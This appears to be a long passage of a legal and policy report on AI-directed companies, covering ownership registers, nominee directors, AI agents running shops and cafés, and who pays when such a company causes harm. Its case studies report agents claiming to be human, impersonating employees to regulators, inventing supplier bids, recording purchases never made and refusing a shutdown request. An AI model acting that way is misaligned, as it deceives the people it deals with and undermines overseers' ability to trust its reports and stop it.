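Under the New York law, a beneficial owner must be an individual and cannot be someone acting as a nominee, intermediary, custodian or agent, as ALB Law Firm's *What you need to know to comply* explains. A wider duty using this definition would, like the IRS's rule on responsible parties, keep the $400-a-month nominee off the form. A company with no human controller would then have no correct name to give.

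American officials also struggle to identify the people behind ordinary LLCs. In July 2026 New York City sent notices to about 17,000 addresses that might owe a new tax on luxury second homes. Trusts, companies and other entities owned more than half of them. The city stood to collect the tax and could visit the buildings, but its finance department told a court that it didn't know enough about these entities to tell whether the person behind one lived in the home, according to *NYC homes hidden behind LLCs complicate pied-à-terre tax rollout* (Brand, 2026).

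### What an American bank has to ask

For most American companies, then, the bank is the institution most likely to ask about owners. FinCEN's customer due diligence rule requires the bank to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a woman holds 20% of a company through one business and 16⅔% through another, so the bank must identify her because she owns 36⅔% in total. Every company that the rule covers has between one and five beneficial owners, because at most four people can own 25% each and the control test always requires one person, who may also be one of those owners.

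A memberless invoice LLC would have no 25% owner, which the rule permits, but it would still need an individual for the control test. FinCEN expects this person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations. As on the IRS form, the AI system is ruled out only because it isn't an individual. A lawyer on retainer who only answers lawsuits doesn't fit the description at all. Since neither qualifies, a truthful application from such a company ought to fail.

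FinCEN wants banks to identify a company's ultimate owners, not "nominees" or "straw men", but makes the customer responsible for naming them. The bank can accept a photocopy of a driving licence and doesn't have to investigate the ownership structure. It may rely on what the customer's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that reasonably call the information into question.

Banks used to have to identify the people behind a company every time it opened a new account. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let them do so only when the company opens its first account, when doubts arise about the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. The founder of a memberless LLC could therefore truthfully name himself to the bank, as he can to the IRS, and withdraw a week later, and the bank might not learn of the change for years.

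In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent. The proposal would keep both the ownership test and the control test, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). Banks could also get ownership information from third parties, but the customer would still have to certify it.

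Apart from the form, banks have one tool, their duty to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions. If a payment looked odd and the named controller could not explain it, the bank would have reason to doubt that this person controlled the company and would have to ask again who did. This wouldn't help with an AI-directed company whose transactions look ordinary, such as an invoice business that pays its hosting bill every month.

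### Identity checks in the United Kingdom

The UK publishes the names of a company's controllers, whom it calls "persons with significant control", and has recently begun to check that they are real people. A person usually qualifies by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise exercising significant influence or control. If nobody qualifies, the company files a statement saying so rather than naming a director, as it would under FATF's last step.

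Since 18 November 2025, new directors and controllers have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national registry, and existing ones were given about a year to do so. Most verify online with a passport or driving licence, or by answering security questions, and receive a personal code to use for each role they hold. They can also verify through an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Acting as a director without verifying is an offence. The registry has postponed the requirements for corporate directors and for the officers of corporate controllers (Companies House, 2025).

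By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity-check requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were in a compliance or enforcement process, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House also credits better detection with stopping over 4,200 suspicious filings, about 2,700 of them attempts to form companies.

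Some of the remaining companies may have directors who don't exist. *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* ("Donald Duck on the board", 2026), published by the Swedish business site Realtid, describes an analysis by the software firm Shareflo. Shareflo counted how many of about three million active private companies were between one and twelve months late with their annual filing. On 1 September 2026 there were 56,710, 139% more than a year before. By 19 September nearly 39,000 of these were still late. In 5,321 of them the directors had verified themselves for other companies, which left 33,675 with no sign of a verified director.

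Shareflo suspects that some of these directors can't verify their identities because they are not who they claim to be. The evidence is indirect, since a company may also file late because its owner is inattentive or has abandoned the business. But these companies had filed on time the year before, and the identity checks are the obvious change since then.

The first convictions, on 16 September 2026, show that the system can catch both unverified directors and colleagues who knowingly let them act. The court fined Jill White £166 for taking part in board decisions and signing accounts without verifying her identity. It fined her fellow director Marc Dillon £307. He had verified his own identity, but he knew of the requirement and took no reasonable steps to stop her from acting (Mondaq, *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*, 2026).

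If White had been a program and Dillon had signed whatever it sent, nobody would have committed this offence. The English invoice company can comply in full. Its director verifies her identity as a director, and the operator verifies his as the owner of the shares, both under their real names. A nominee shareholder who falsely claimed to own the shares herself would also pass verification, because her passport would be genuine.

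### The European Union

A 2018 EU directive gave any member of the public access to the names of companies' beneficial owners. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck that provision down in a case against Luxembourg's business register, holding that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. Authorities kept their access, and a 2024 directive requires member states to give access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering.

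Journalists and campaigners have found many hidden owners by comparing registers across countries, so the ruling removed one of the few checks that do not depend on an official opening an investigation. The loss is smaller for an AI-directed company, because a published register would have given the operator's name but no information about the software.

A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It counts anyone with 25% or more of a company as a beneficial owner, where the older rule required more than 25%. It also explicitly includes informal agreements and informal nominee arrangements as other means of control. If a company has tried every means of identifying a beneficial owner and found none, it must report this with reasons, along with the details of its senior managers.

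This last rule suits AI-directed companies better than FATF's fallback alone. A German official who looked up a company run by software could see that the company had found no controller, and would not mistake the manager for one. If the two LLCs that own each other existed under a European country's law, they would have to put their position in writing. Brensing's proposed Cyprus company would be an easier case, because a human controls the holding company above it and would be listed on the register.

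### Declaring that a director is a nominee

Under its 2022 revision, Recommendation 24 also requires countries to ban nominees, license them, or make them disclose their status and the person they act for. The first assessment of a Caribbean country under the revised standard was due at a meeting in November 2026, according to CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24, Part 4* (2024), so it is too early to know how well countries enforce it.

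The EU regulation will require nominee directors and shareholders to tell the company whom they act for, and the company to pass this on to the register. Singapore has required companies to keep a register of nominee directors for some years, and since 2025 they have also had to file the information with the government. Under Singapore's rules, a director is a nominee if she is accustomed or obliged to follow the wishes of "any other person".

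These rules would cover the woman who signs for the invoice business if she is following the operator. He told her to sign whatever the system sent, so he is her nominator and she would have to name him. The rules could miss her if nobody directed the system any more, because FATF defines a nominator as an individual or a legal person who gives the instructions. If the operator had died and his heirs took no interest, she could truthfully say that she acted on no other person's instructions, and the register would show her as an independent director. A legislature could fix this by adding "or of an automated system" to the definition, but it would then have to decide how often a director may agree with software before she counts as its nominee.

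### How well the checks work when someone tests them

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) tested how firms that form companies actually carry out ownership checks, whereas most of the evidence concerns what they are supposed to do. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Posing as business consultants who wanted a company set up confidentially, they asked what identity documents they would have to supply. They varied the details at random so that they could trace differences in the replies to the wording. Some emails mentioned the international rules, some offered extra money to avoid them, and some gave the customer a background that should have suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

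Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no measurable difference, even when the reminder mentioned penalties. Offering to pay more made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Warning signs in the customer's background affected firms' responses less than a risk-based system requires.

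The researchers did not buy most of these companies, so the figures measure only what firms asked for by email. Some firms might have asked for more before taking payment, and those that never replied may have been more careful than those that did. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and many countries have since passed stricter laws.

FATF's 2022 review suggests that laws have improved faster than practice. Of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed, 52% had the laws needed to identify and verify the owners of companies, but only 9% were using them effectively. New Zealand's success against nominees is a counterexample, but it comes from one small country.

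AI makes one part of the experiment's result more worrying. A few careless firms were always enough to let a determined customer get past the checks, but finding one took the patience to email hundreds of firms until one forgot to ask for a passport. An AI agent can do that overnight for very little money, so customers without that patience can now get past the checks too.

### What a verified name proves

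A successful identity check establishes that a particular human exists and that the person presenting the document is probably its owner. It links that human to a role on a form but doesn't show that she performs the role. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) reports that FinCEN, a US regulator, distinguishes verifying someone's identity from independently establishing that they own or control the company.

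When the UK introduced its identity checks, the government promised that Companies House would "know who is really behind a company". The checks fulfil that promise when a director has invented a name or used a stolen passport, but not when a genuine nominee conceals her principal.

A verified name is still useful. A court can summon a person with a real address and question her under oath about who sends her instructions. A ban from acting as a director also works better when the registry can recognise the same person under a new appointment. Neville Taylor's more than 400 directorships would now appear under one verified identity, so an official could spot the pattern before the companies failed. An operator who used one nominee for 200 AI-directed companies would risk being detected in the same way.

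Officials could also test whether the named person knows the business. A bank employee might call the invoice company's director and ask why it changed hosting providers. Such questions would expose many human nominees today, but they would work less well against a director who was getting answers from the AI system during the call.

### Declaring AI control

One remedy would be to add a question to the annual filing asking whether an AI system makes the company's decisions. This would cost little, and honest companies would mostly answer it. A false answer would give prosecutors a simple charge, much as New Zealand charged the director of the company behind the arms flight with making false statements.

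The question is hard to word. If it covered any decision made by software, a company whose software reorders stock would have to answer yes. If it covered only decisions that no human approves, the invoice company could answer no, because its director signs the contracts. The UK's shadow-director test, whether the directors are accustomed to following instructions, falls between the two. But the director could claim to have considered and agreed with every proposal, and the only evidence against her might be that she approved 300 contracts in two years without changing a word.

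A better question would be who has power over the system, because it has a factual answer. The company could state who can change the system's instructions, who can shut it down, and whose account pays for the computing. Investigators can check each answer against a cloud provider's records without having to judge how hard a director thought. For the invoice company, all three answers would be the operator. At present, no document has to mention the operator's role if someone else appears to own the shares.

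If the answer were "nobody", the registry could refuse the filing until someone took responsibility. This wouldn't catch a liar, and an operator who hides behind a nominee already has a reason to lie. It would mainly help with companies whose owners have been careless, or who believe that an autonomous company is lawful and want to run one openly.

### Registering the agents themselves

Other proposals attach an identity to the software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) considers identifiers that would show the other party to a transaction that it is dealing with an AI agent, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier could also lead to information about the system and the people responsible for it. The paper recognises that someone who runs an agent on their own equipment could avoid these measures, and suggests that firms supplying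 computing and online services might apply pressure instead.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent could prove its authority. The scheme extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An identity token shows who the user is, an agent token identifies the software, and a delegation token, signed by the user, records what the agent may do. A supplier could check all three before accepting an order, and refuse an $18,000 order if the delegation token limited orders to $5,000.

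Checking the token shows the supplier whether anyone validly authorised the agent, which is the question Blycha and colleagues raised. It would be less help in finding out who is behind the company. If the hosting provider checked the invoice company's agent, the token might show that the company had authorised it. The company's registry entry would name the director, who would have signed the delegation because the system asked her to. Each record would be accurate, and an investigator could follow them from the agent to the company, to the director, and back to the agent.

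The tokens become more useful if the authority has to start with a natural person rather than a company. The scheme would then produce a dated record of a human granting specific powers, which no company register now holds. A nominee could still sign the grant, but she would be putting her name to the powers themselves, including the power to spend $70,000, and might charge more than $400 a month to do so.

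## What AI systems have done as founders, managers and board members

Most AI systems given board seats or the title of chief executive have had little power. The AI systems that have run businesses have run only small ones, under a company whose owners held the lease and paid the bills.

### Corporate titles

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data about life-science companies and recommended whether to invest in them. The press reported that it had a vote, but Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as an observer. He also said the directors had agreed not to invest in any company without VITAL's support, which gave it something close to a veto, but only for as long as they kept to the agreement.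 VITAL was a narrow scoring tool, far less capable than current AI systems.

In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu would speed up workflows and act as a data hub for daily decisions, a description that would also fit office software. The subsidiary still had a human-run parent company, so the title seems to have been mainly publicity. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced a more limited role for Aiden Insight, an AI board observer that could contribute to discussions but not vote.

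SKAI has the strongest formal position. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025 that SKAI would be an independent voting member of its board. Its vote can decide a matter only when the human members are nearly evenly split, and no reported decision seems to have depended on it. The state owns the fund and could remove SKAI.

AI tools that hold no formal title are less visible but may affect more decisions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes directors who use AI tools to get through their board papers and draft challenging questions for meetings. It also reports that asset managers, who vote on behalf of millions of investors, have begun to replace outside voting advisers with their own AI tools for analysing shareholder proposals. In both cases, a person still casts the vote.

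In 2026, AI systems that actually ran small businesses from day to day also came to be called chief executives. Manfred, the agent that ClawBank says formed its own company, may be one example, though it has published no trading results. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run, has produced much more evidence.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs began with a shop in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

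Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. For part of two days it claimed to be human and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer. These results are old and are poor evidence of what current models can do.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

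Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, but this helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents running on the same model and so sharing its blind spots. Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other would have the same weakness, because one program would make the decisions for both.

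Claudius remained easy to fool about who had authority. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control. If the business had been an LLC whose agreement treated Claudius's decisions as the company's own, Mihir could have argued that his appointment was valid.

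Employees also stopped two mistakes that could have had legal consequences. Claudius exceeded its authority by trying to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which a 1958 law forbids. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a human had to approve each purchase. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

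The *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in its offices with less friendly customers. According to Futurism, the agent had $1,000 to spend, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. That result is also old. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought humans could not do much better than the machine at Anthropic. Petersson has an interest in this being true, but the improvement fits the trend between the two phases.

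### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It found decorators online, instructed them by telephone and paid them. It also interviewed job applicants, but did not always tell them it was an AI, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

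Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right, and after five months a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what it cost to run the AI model. That averages about $130 a day, while Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

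Luna's budget fell by about $40,000, but the shop has probably lost more than that. The $40,000 and the shop's takings would have covered about $60,000 of costs. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to about $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and two full-time employees, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the costs from other funds.

Luna's commercial judgment was also weak. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was at the counter. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The founders say they want to learn how AI managers behave before other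 companies start using them. Press coverage brings in curious visitors whom an ordinary gift shop would not get, so the shop's sales may overstate how well Luna runs it.

### How Luna managed people

In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Stan reports that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training beforehand, whereas etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. In both accounts Luna was slow to act, and Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much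 sooner.

Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. The workers had some protection because Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. One clerk, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. When Luna asked him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. But he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

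Luna had wide access but owned nothing. Andon Labs obtained the shop's permits, employed its staff and paid for the model. Luna told Sherwood News that it used outside services for payments, the till and personnel, and that Andon Labs handled all the computing. The bank account presumably belongs to Andon Labs too. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened, Luna wrote that Andon Labs had given it a "real lease", but Luna is not a party to that lease.

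### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. Euronews (2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, Mona also interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put sales at more than $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

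Mona's purchasing was erratic. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. According to Petersson, though, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

The outdoor seating permit shows that software can get official approval when an office does not check identity. Mona applied through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification, and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official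 who received such an email would have believed the employee had made the request, and could have held that employee responsible for it.

Willison objects that the suppliers and officials who dealt with Mona's mistakes never agreed to take part in an experiment. He wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. This approval step would have caught the mistakes with the eggs and the emails, but it would also have removed much of the autonomy that Andon Labs set out to test.

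### Simulated businesses, and larger ones

In Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench 2, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

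Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a version of the test where models competed with one another, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the human estimate, if the two versions are comparable, and newer models have come out since. Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar deception by several earlier Claude models, with an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a partial relapse in Fable 5. Petersson has said that the more ruthless models in his tests made more money. So a founder who chose the most profitable system might be choosing one that cheats the company's suppliers.

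A 2026 trial at *Fortune* tested how an agent copes with many customers at once. About 25 journalists asked the agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests it was harder to fool than Claudius. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the conference. When one journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human, it refused. The refusal may have been correct, because the journalist was a customer and not its operator. Andon Labs could still have switched it off.

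People have also begun to trust agents with larger sums. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Build Biotech Labs as Start-Ups Shrink to Single Operators* describes two entrepreneurs, Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, whose agent manages a budget of about $500,000 to build an automated laboratory. It buys the instruments and tells human contractors how to install them. The pair had already built two such laboratories and wrote their expertise into the agent, so it is following a plan they had tested.

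### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, allows a more systematic comparison from year to year than anecdotes about shops. Agents attempt real freelance projects that human professionals have completed for pay, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

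Each project in the index comes with a brief and ends when the agent delivers the work. Someone else has already found the client and agreed the price. Luna's worst failures, such as forgetting its own attendance policy, happened between tasks, when nobody had told it what to do next. The index doesn't test for such failures. If the AI system that runs the invoice business had Fable 5.2's abilities, it could do much of the work the company now buys from freelancers, but the score doesn't show whether it would remember to cancel the $18,000 hosting contract before it renewed.

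The index may also understate what an AI-run company could do, because a company can turn down work it does badly and retry tasks it fails.

### Control over months

The longest of these trials, the vending machine at Anthropic, was more than a year old by mid-2026, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes it as still running autonomously. Petersson attributes the difference between the machine and the shop to agents doing better at simpler operations. The invoice business is more like the vending machine than the shop, because it has no premises or shifts and its main product is code. The gift shop's losses are therefore weak evidence that an AI system could not run a small software company.

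They are better evidence about what happens when money runs short. Luna has kept running its shop at a loss for months because its backers want to see what it does. An ordinary owner would probably have closed the shop or replaced the manager. A memberless LLC would have no backer to cover its losses, and the invoice business's $70,000 in the bank would not last through many months of losses like Luna's.

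Every one of these AI systems also worked under people who could correct it. Andon Labs reminded Luna of its policy, and Anthropic's staff removed the false chief executive. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets anyone hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a phone. Its customers may watch their agents less closely than Andon Labs watches Luna. None of the trials has tested whether an AI system could keep a business going with nobody watching, or keep control of one whose owner wanted it back.

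## Who pays when an AI-directed company does harm

Andon Labs could cover Luna's losses and correct its mistakes. An outsider harmed by an AI-directed company needs a defendant with money, and the company itself may have very little.

Suppose a construction firm uses the English invoice company's tool to turn its suppliers' invoices into payment instructions. The AI system releases an untested update that mixes up account numbers, and the firm pays $2,000,000 into the wrong accounts, mostly abroad, and cannot get it back. The invoice company has $100,000 in assets, as before, and no insurance. The director has $30,000 in savings, and the operator is worth $500,000.

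Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, so the best guide is a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which barristers drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. The final version, published on 7 July 2026, covers harm that nobody intended, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Judges need not follow it, but Whittaker (2026), who sat on the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements.

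### The company

The construction firm's contract is with the company, which had to provide its service with reasonable care. The firm must prove that releasing an untested update fell short of that standard and caused the loss, but not that any human knew about the update. The company might reply that the firm was careless too, perhaps because it ignored its bank's warnings that the account names didn't match. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce expects this partial defence, contributory negligence, to work for AI harms as it does for other harms.

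Blaming the AI system would not help the company. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after a passenger relied on its chatbot's wrong account of bereavement fares. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was as responsible for its answers as for a static page (Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*). Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists the elements of negligent misrepresentation as a duty of care, an untrue statement, negligence in making it, reliance and loss, none of which depends on what the chatbot intended. The case is a weaker guide to how a company and its software supplier should share a loss, because there was apparently no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot (Lenczner Slaght 2024).

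A victim who has no contract with the company would find it harder to sue. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, so it pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. But an AI system is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The victim has to show that the company was careless in its own use of the system, or that it owed a duty it could not delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya says a company that owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if its decision to use AI was not negligent.

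The construction firm should win its judgment for $2,000,000, and the company will then go into liquidation. If the code and the domain name can't be sold and the liquidator's costs are $20,000, the firm will receive about $50,000 of the $70,000 in the bank, or 2.5% of its loss.

### The director

A director is not liable for her company's debts just because she is a director. To recover money from her, the construction firm would have to show that she had wronged it herself. The House of Lords made this difficult for financial losses in *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998). It refused to hold a managing director liable for his company's careless advice because he had not personally taken on responsibility to the customers. The construction firm would have difficulty showing that the invoice company's director had taken on such responsibility, because she has never dealt with the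 firm.

The liquidator has a better claim, because he can sue her on the company's behalf for breach of her duty of care. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors ought to expect harm of this kind, even if nobody could predict the particular error, because AI agents in published incidents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible things. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. The invoice company's director did neither. But the liquidator must also prove that a careful director would have prevented the loss, and even a director who insisted on tests might have missed this error.

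She could also be liable for wrongful trading if she kept the company going after she should have realised that it could not avoid insolvent liquidation. That claim covers only the further losses after that point, when the $2,000,000 was already gone. A liquidator with $50,000 is unlikely to spend much of it suing a woman with $30,000. She is more likely to be banned from acting as a director.

### The operator

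The operator has most of the money, so the firm might try to hold him liable. The law treats an AI system as the tool of whoever uses it, and the firm could argue that the system acted for him and not for the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer who keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control to be liable for it, and the operator has all three powers. But the system served the company's customers in the company's name, so a court would normally treat the company as the user. The operator would be more likely to be held liable if the account with the model's supplier were in his own name.

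The firm could also sue the operator for negligence. Whittaker reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and the operator set the system running, told the director to sign whatever it sent, and stopped checking. He would answer that he neither controlled nor foresaw the update. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that owners may escape liability in this way, leaving outsiders to bear the risk while the owners take the benefits. Blycha and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a person who leaves an unpredictable system unsupervised can foresee that it will do something unpredictable. The operator's stronger defence is that English law seldom makes people pay for purely financial losses that they carelessly cause to strangers.

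A California law in force since 1 January 2026 bars businesses that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. An operator sued there could not argue that the AI had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected the error.

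The remaining route is veil piercing, in which a court makes owners pay a company's debts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists the usual American grounds: the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its assets with their own, or used it to mask a fraud. Too little capital is rarely enough alone. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued the man behind ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this arrangement did not by itself make him liable. An operator who split a business among 200 AI-directed companies could cite that case in defence.

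For the invoice company, $100,000 is respectable capital. The operator runs a greater risk if he pays his own rent from the company's account. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes the lawyer Katherine Forrest as saying that a parent company's liability would also depend on whether corporate formalities were kept up. An AI system would probably keep them up better than most small business owners, since it can draft minutes for every meeting at almost no cost. Well-kept records are therefore weak evidence that a person was in charge of an AI-directed company.

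English courts rarely pierce the corporate veil. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the Supreme Court largely limited it to people who use a company to evade an existing obligation, which doesn't describe the operator, because he owed the construction firm nothing before the error. But if he is a shadow director, the liquidator can bring much the same claims against him as against the director, and he has enough money to be worth suing.

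If the firm won all these claims in full, it would collect about $580,000, or 29% of its loss, before paying its lawyers. It is more likely to get the $50,000 and perhaps a settlement from the operator.

### The developer

The developer of the underlying model has the best defences and far more money than the others. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks that someone who builds a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for harm it causes. The maker of a general-purpose model is, in most circumstances, unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. So a business that sold the operator a ready-made "invoice agent" would be at risk, but the company that supplied the model inside it probably would not.

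Product liability law lets people harmed by defective products recover damages without proving fault. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not count pure software as a product, and the Law Commission intends to review this. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. But both laws cover injuries and damage to private property, not a business's financial losses, so neither would help the construction firm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability.

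*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other claims that legal scholars have proposed against developers, one for defective design and one for unjust enrichment. The second would make a developer give up profits it had gained unfairly at others' expense. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a seller of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. However, Workday did a specific job for employers, whereas a model supplier sells the same general service to everyone.

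On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state cites incidents including a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A ruling could help define what precautions developers owe the public. But OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while the developer in the invoice company's case only supplied a model to someone else.

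### The same loss at a memberless LLC

Now suppose the business is instead a memberless American LLC from which the operator withdrew three years ago. The LLC has the same $100,000, so the construction firm still gets about $50,000 from it. The developer's defences are much the same. The construction firm has no director to sue, and it can't pierce the veil in the ordinary way because the LLC has no owner.

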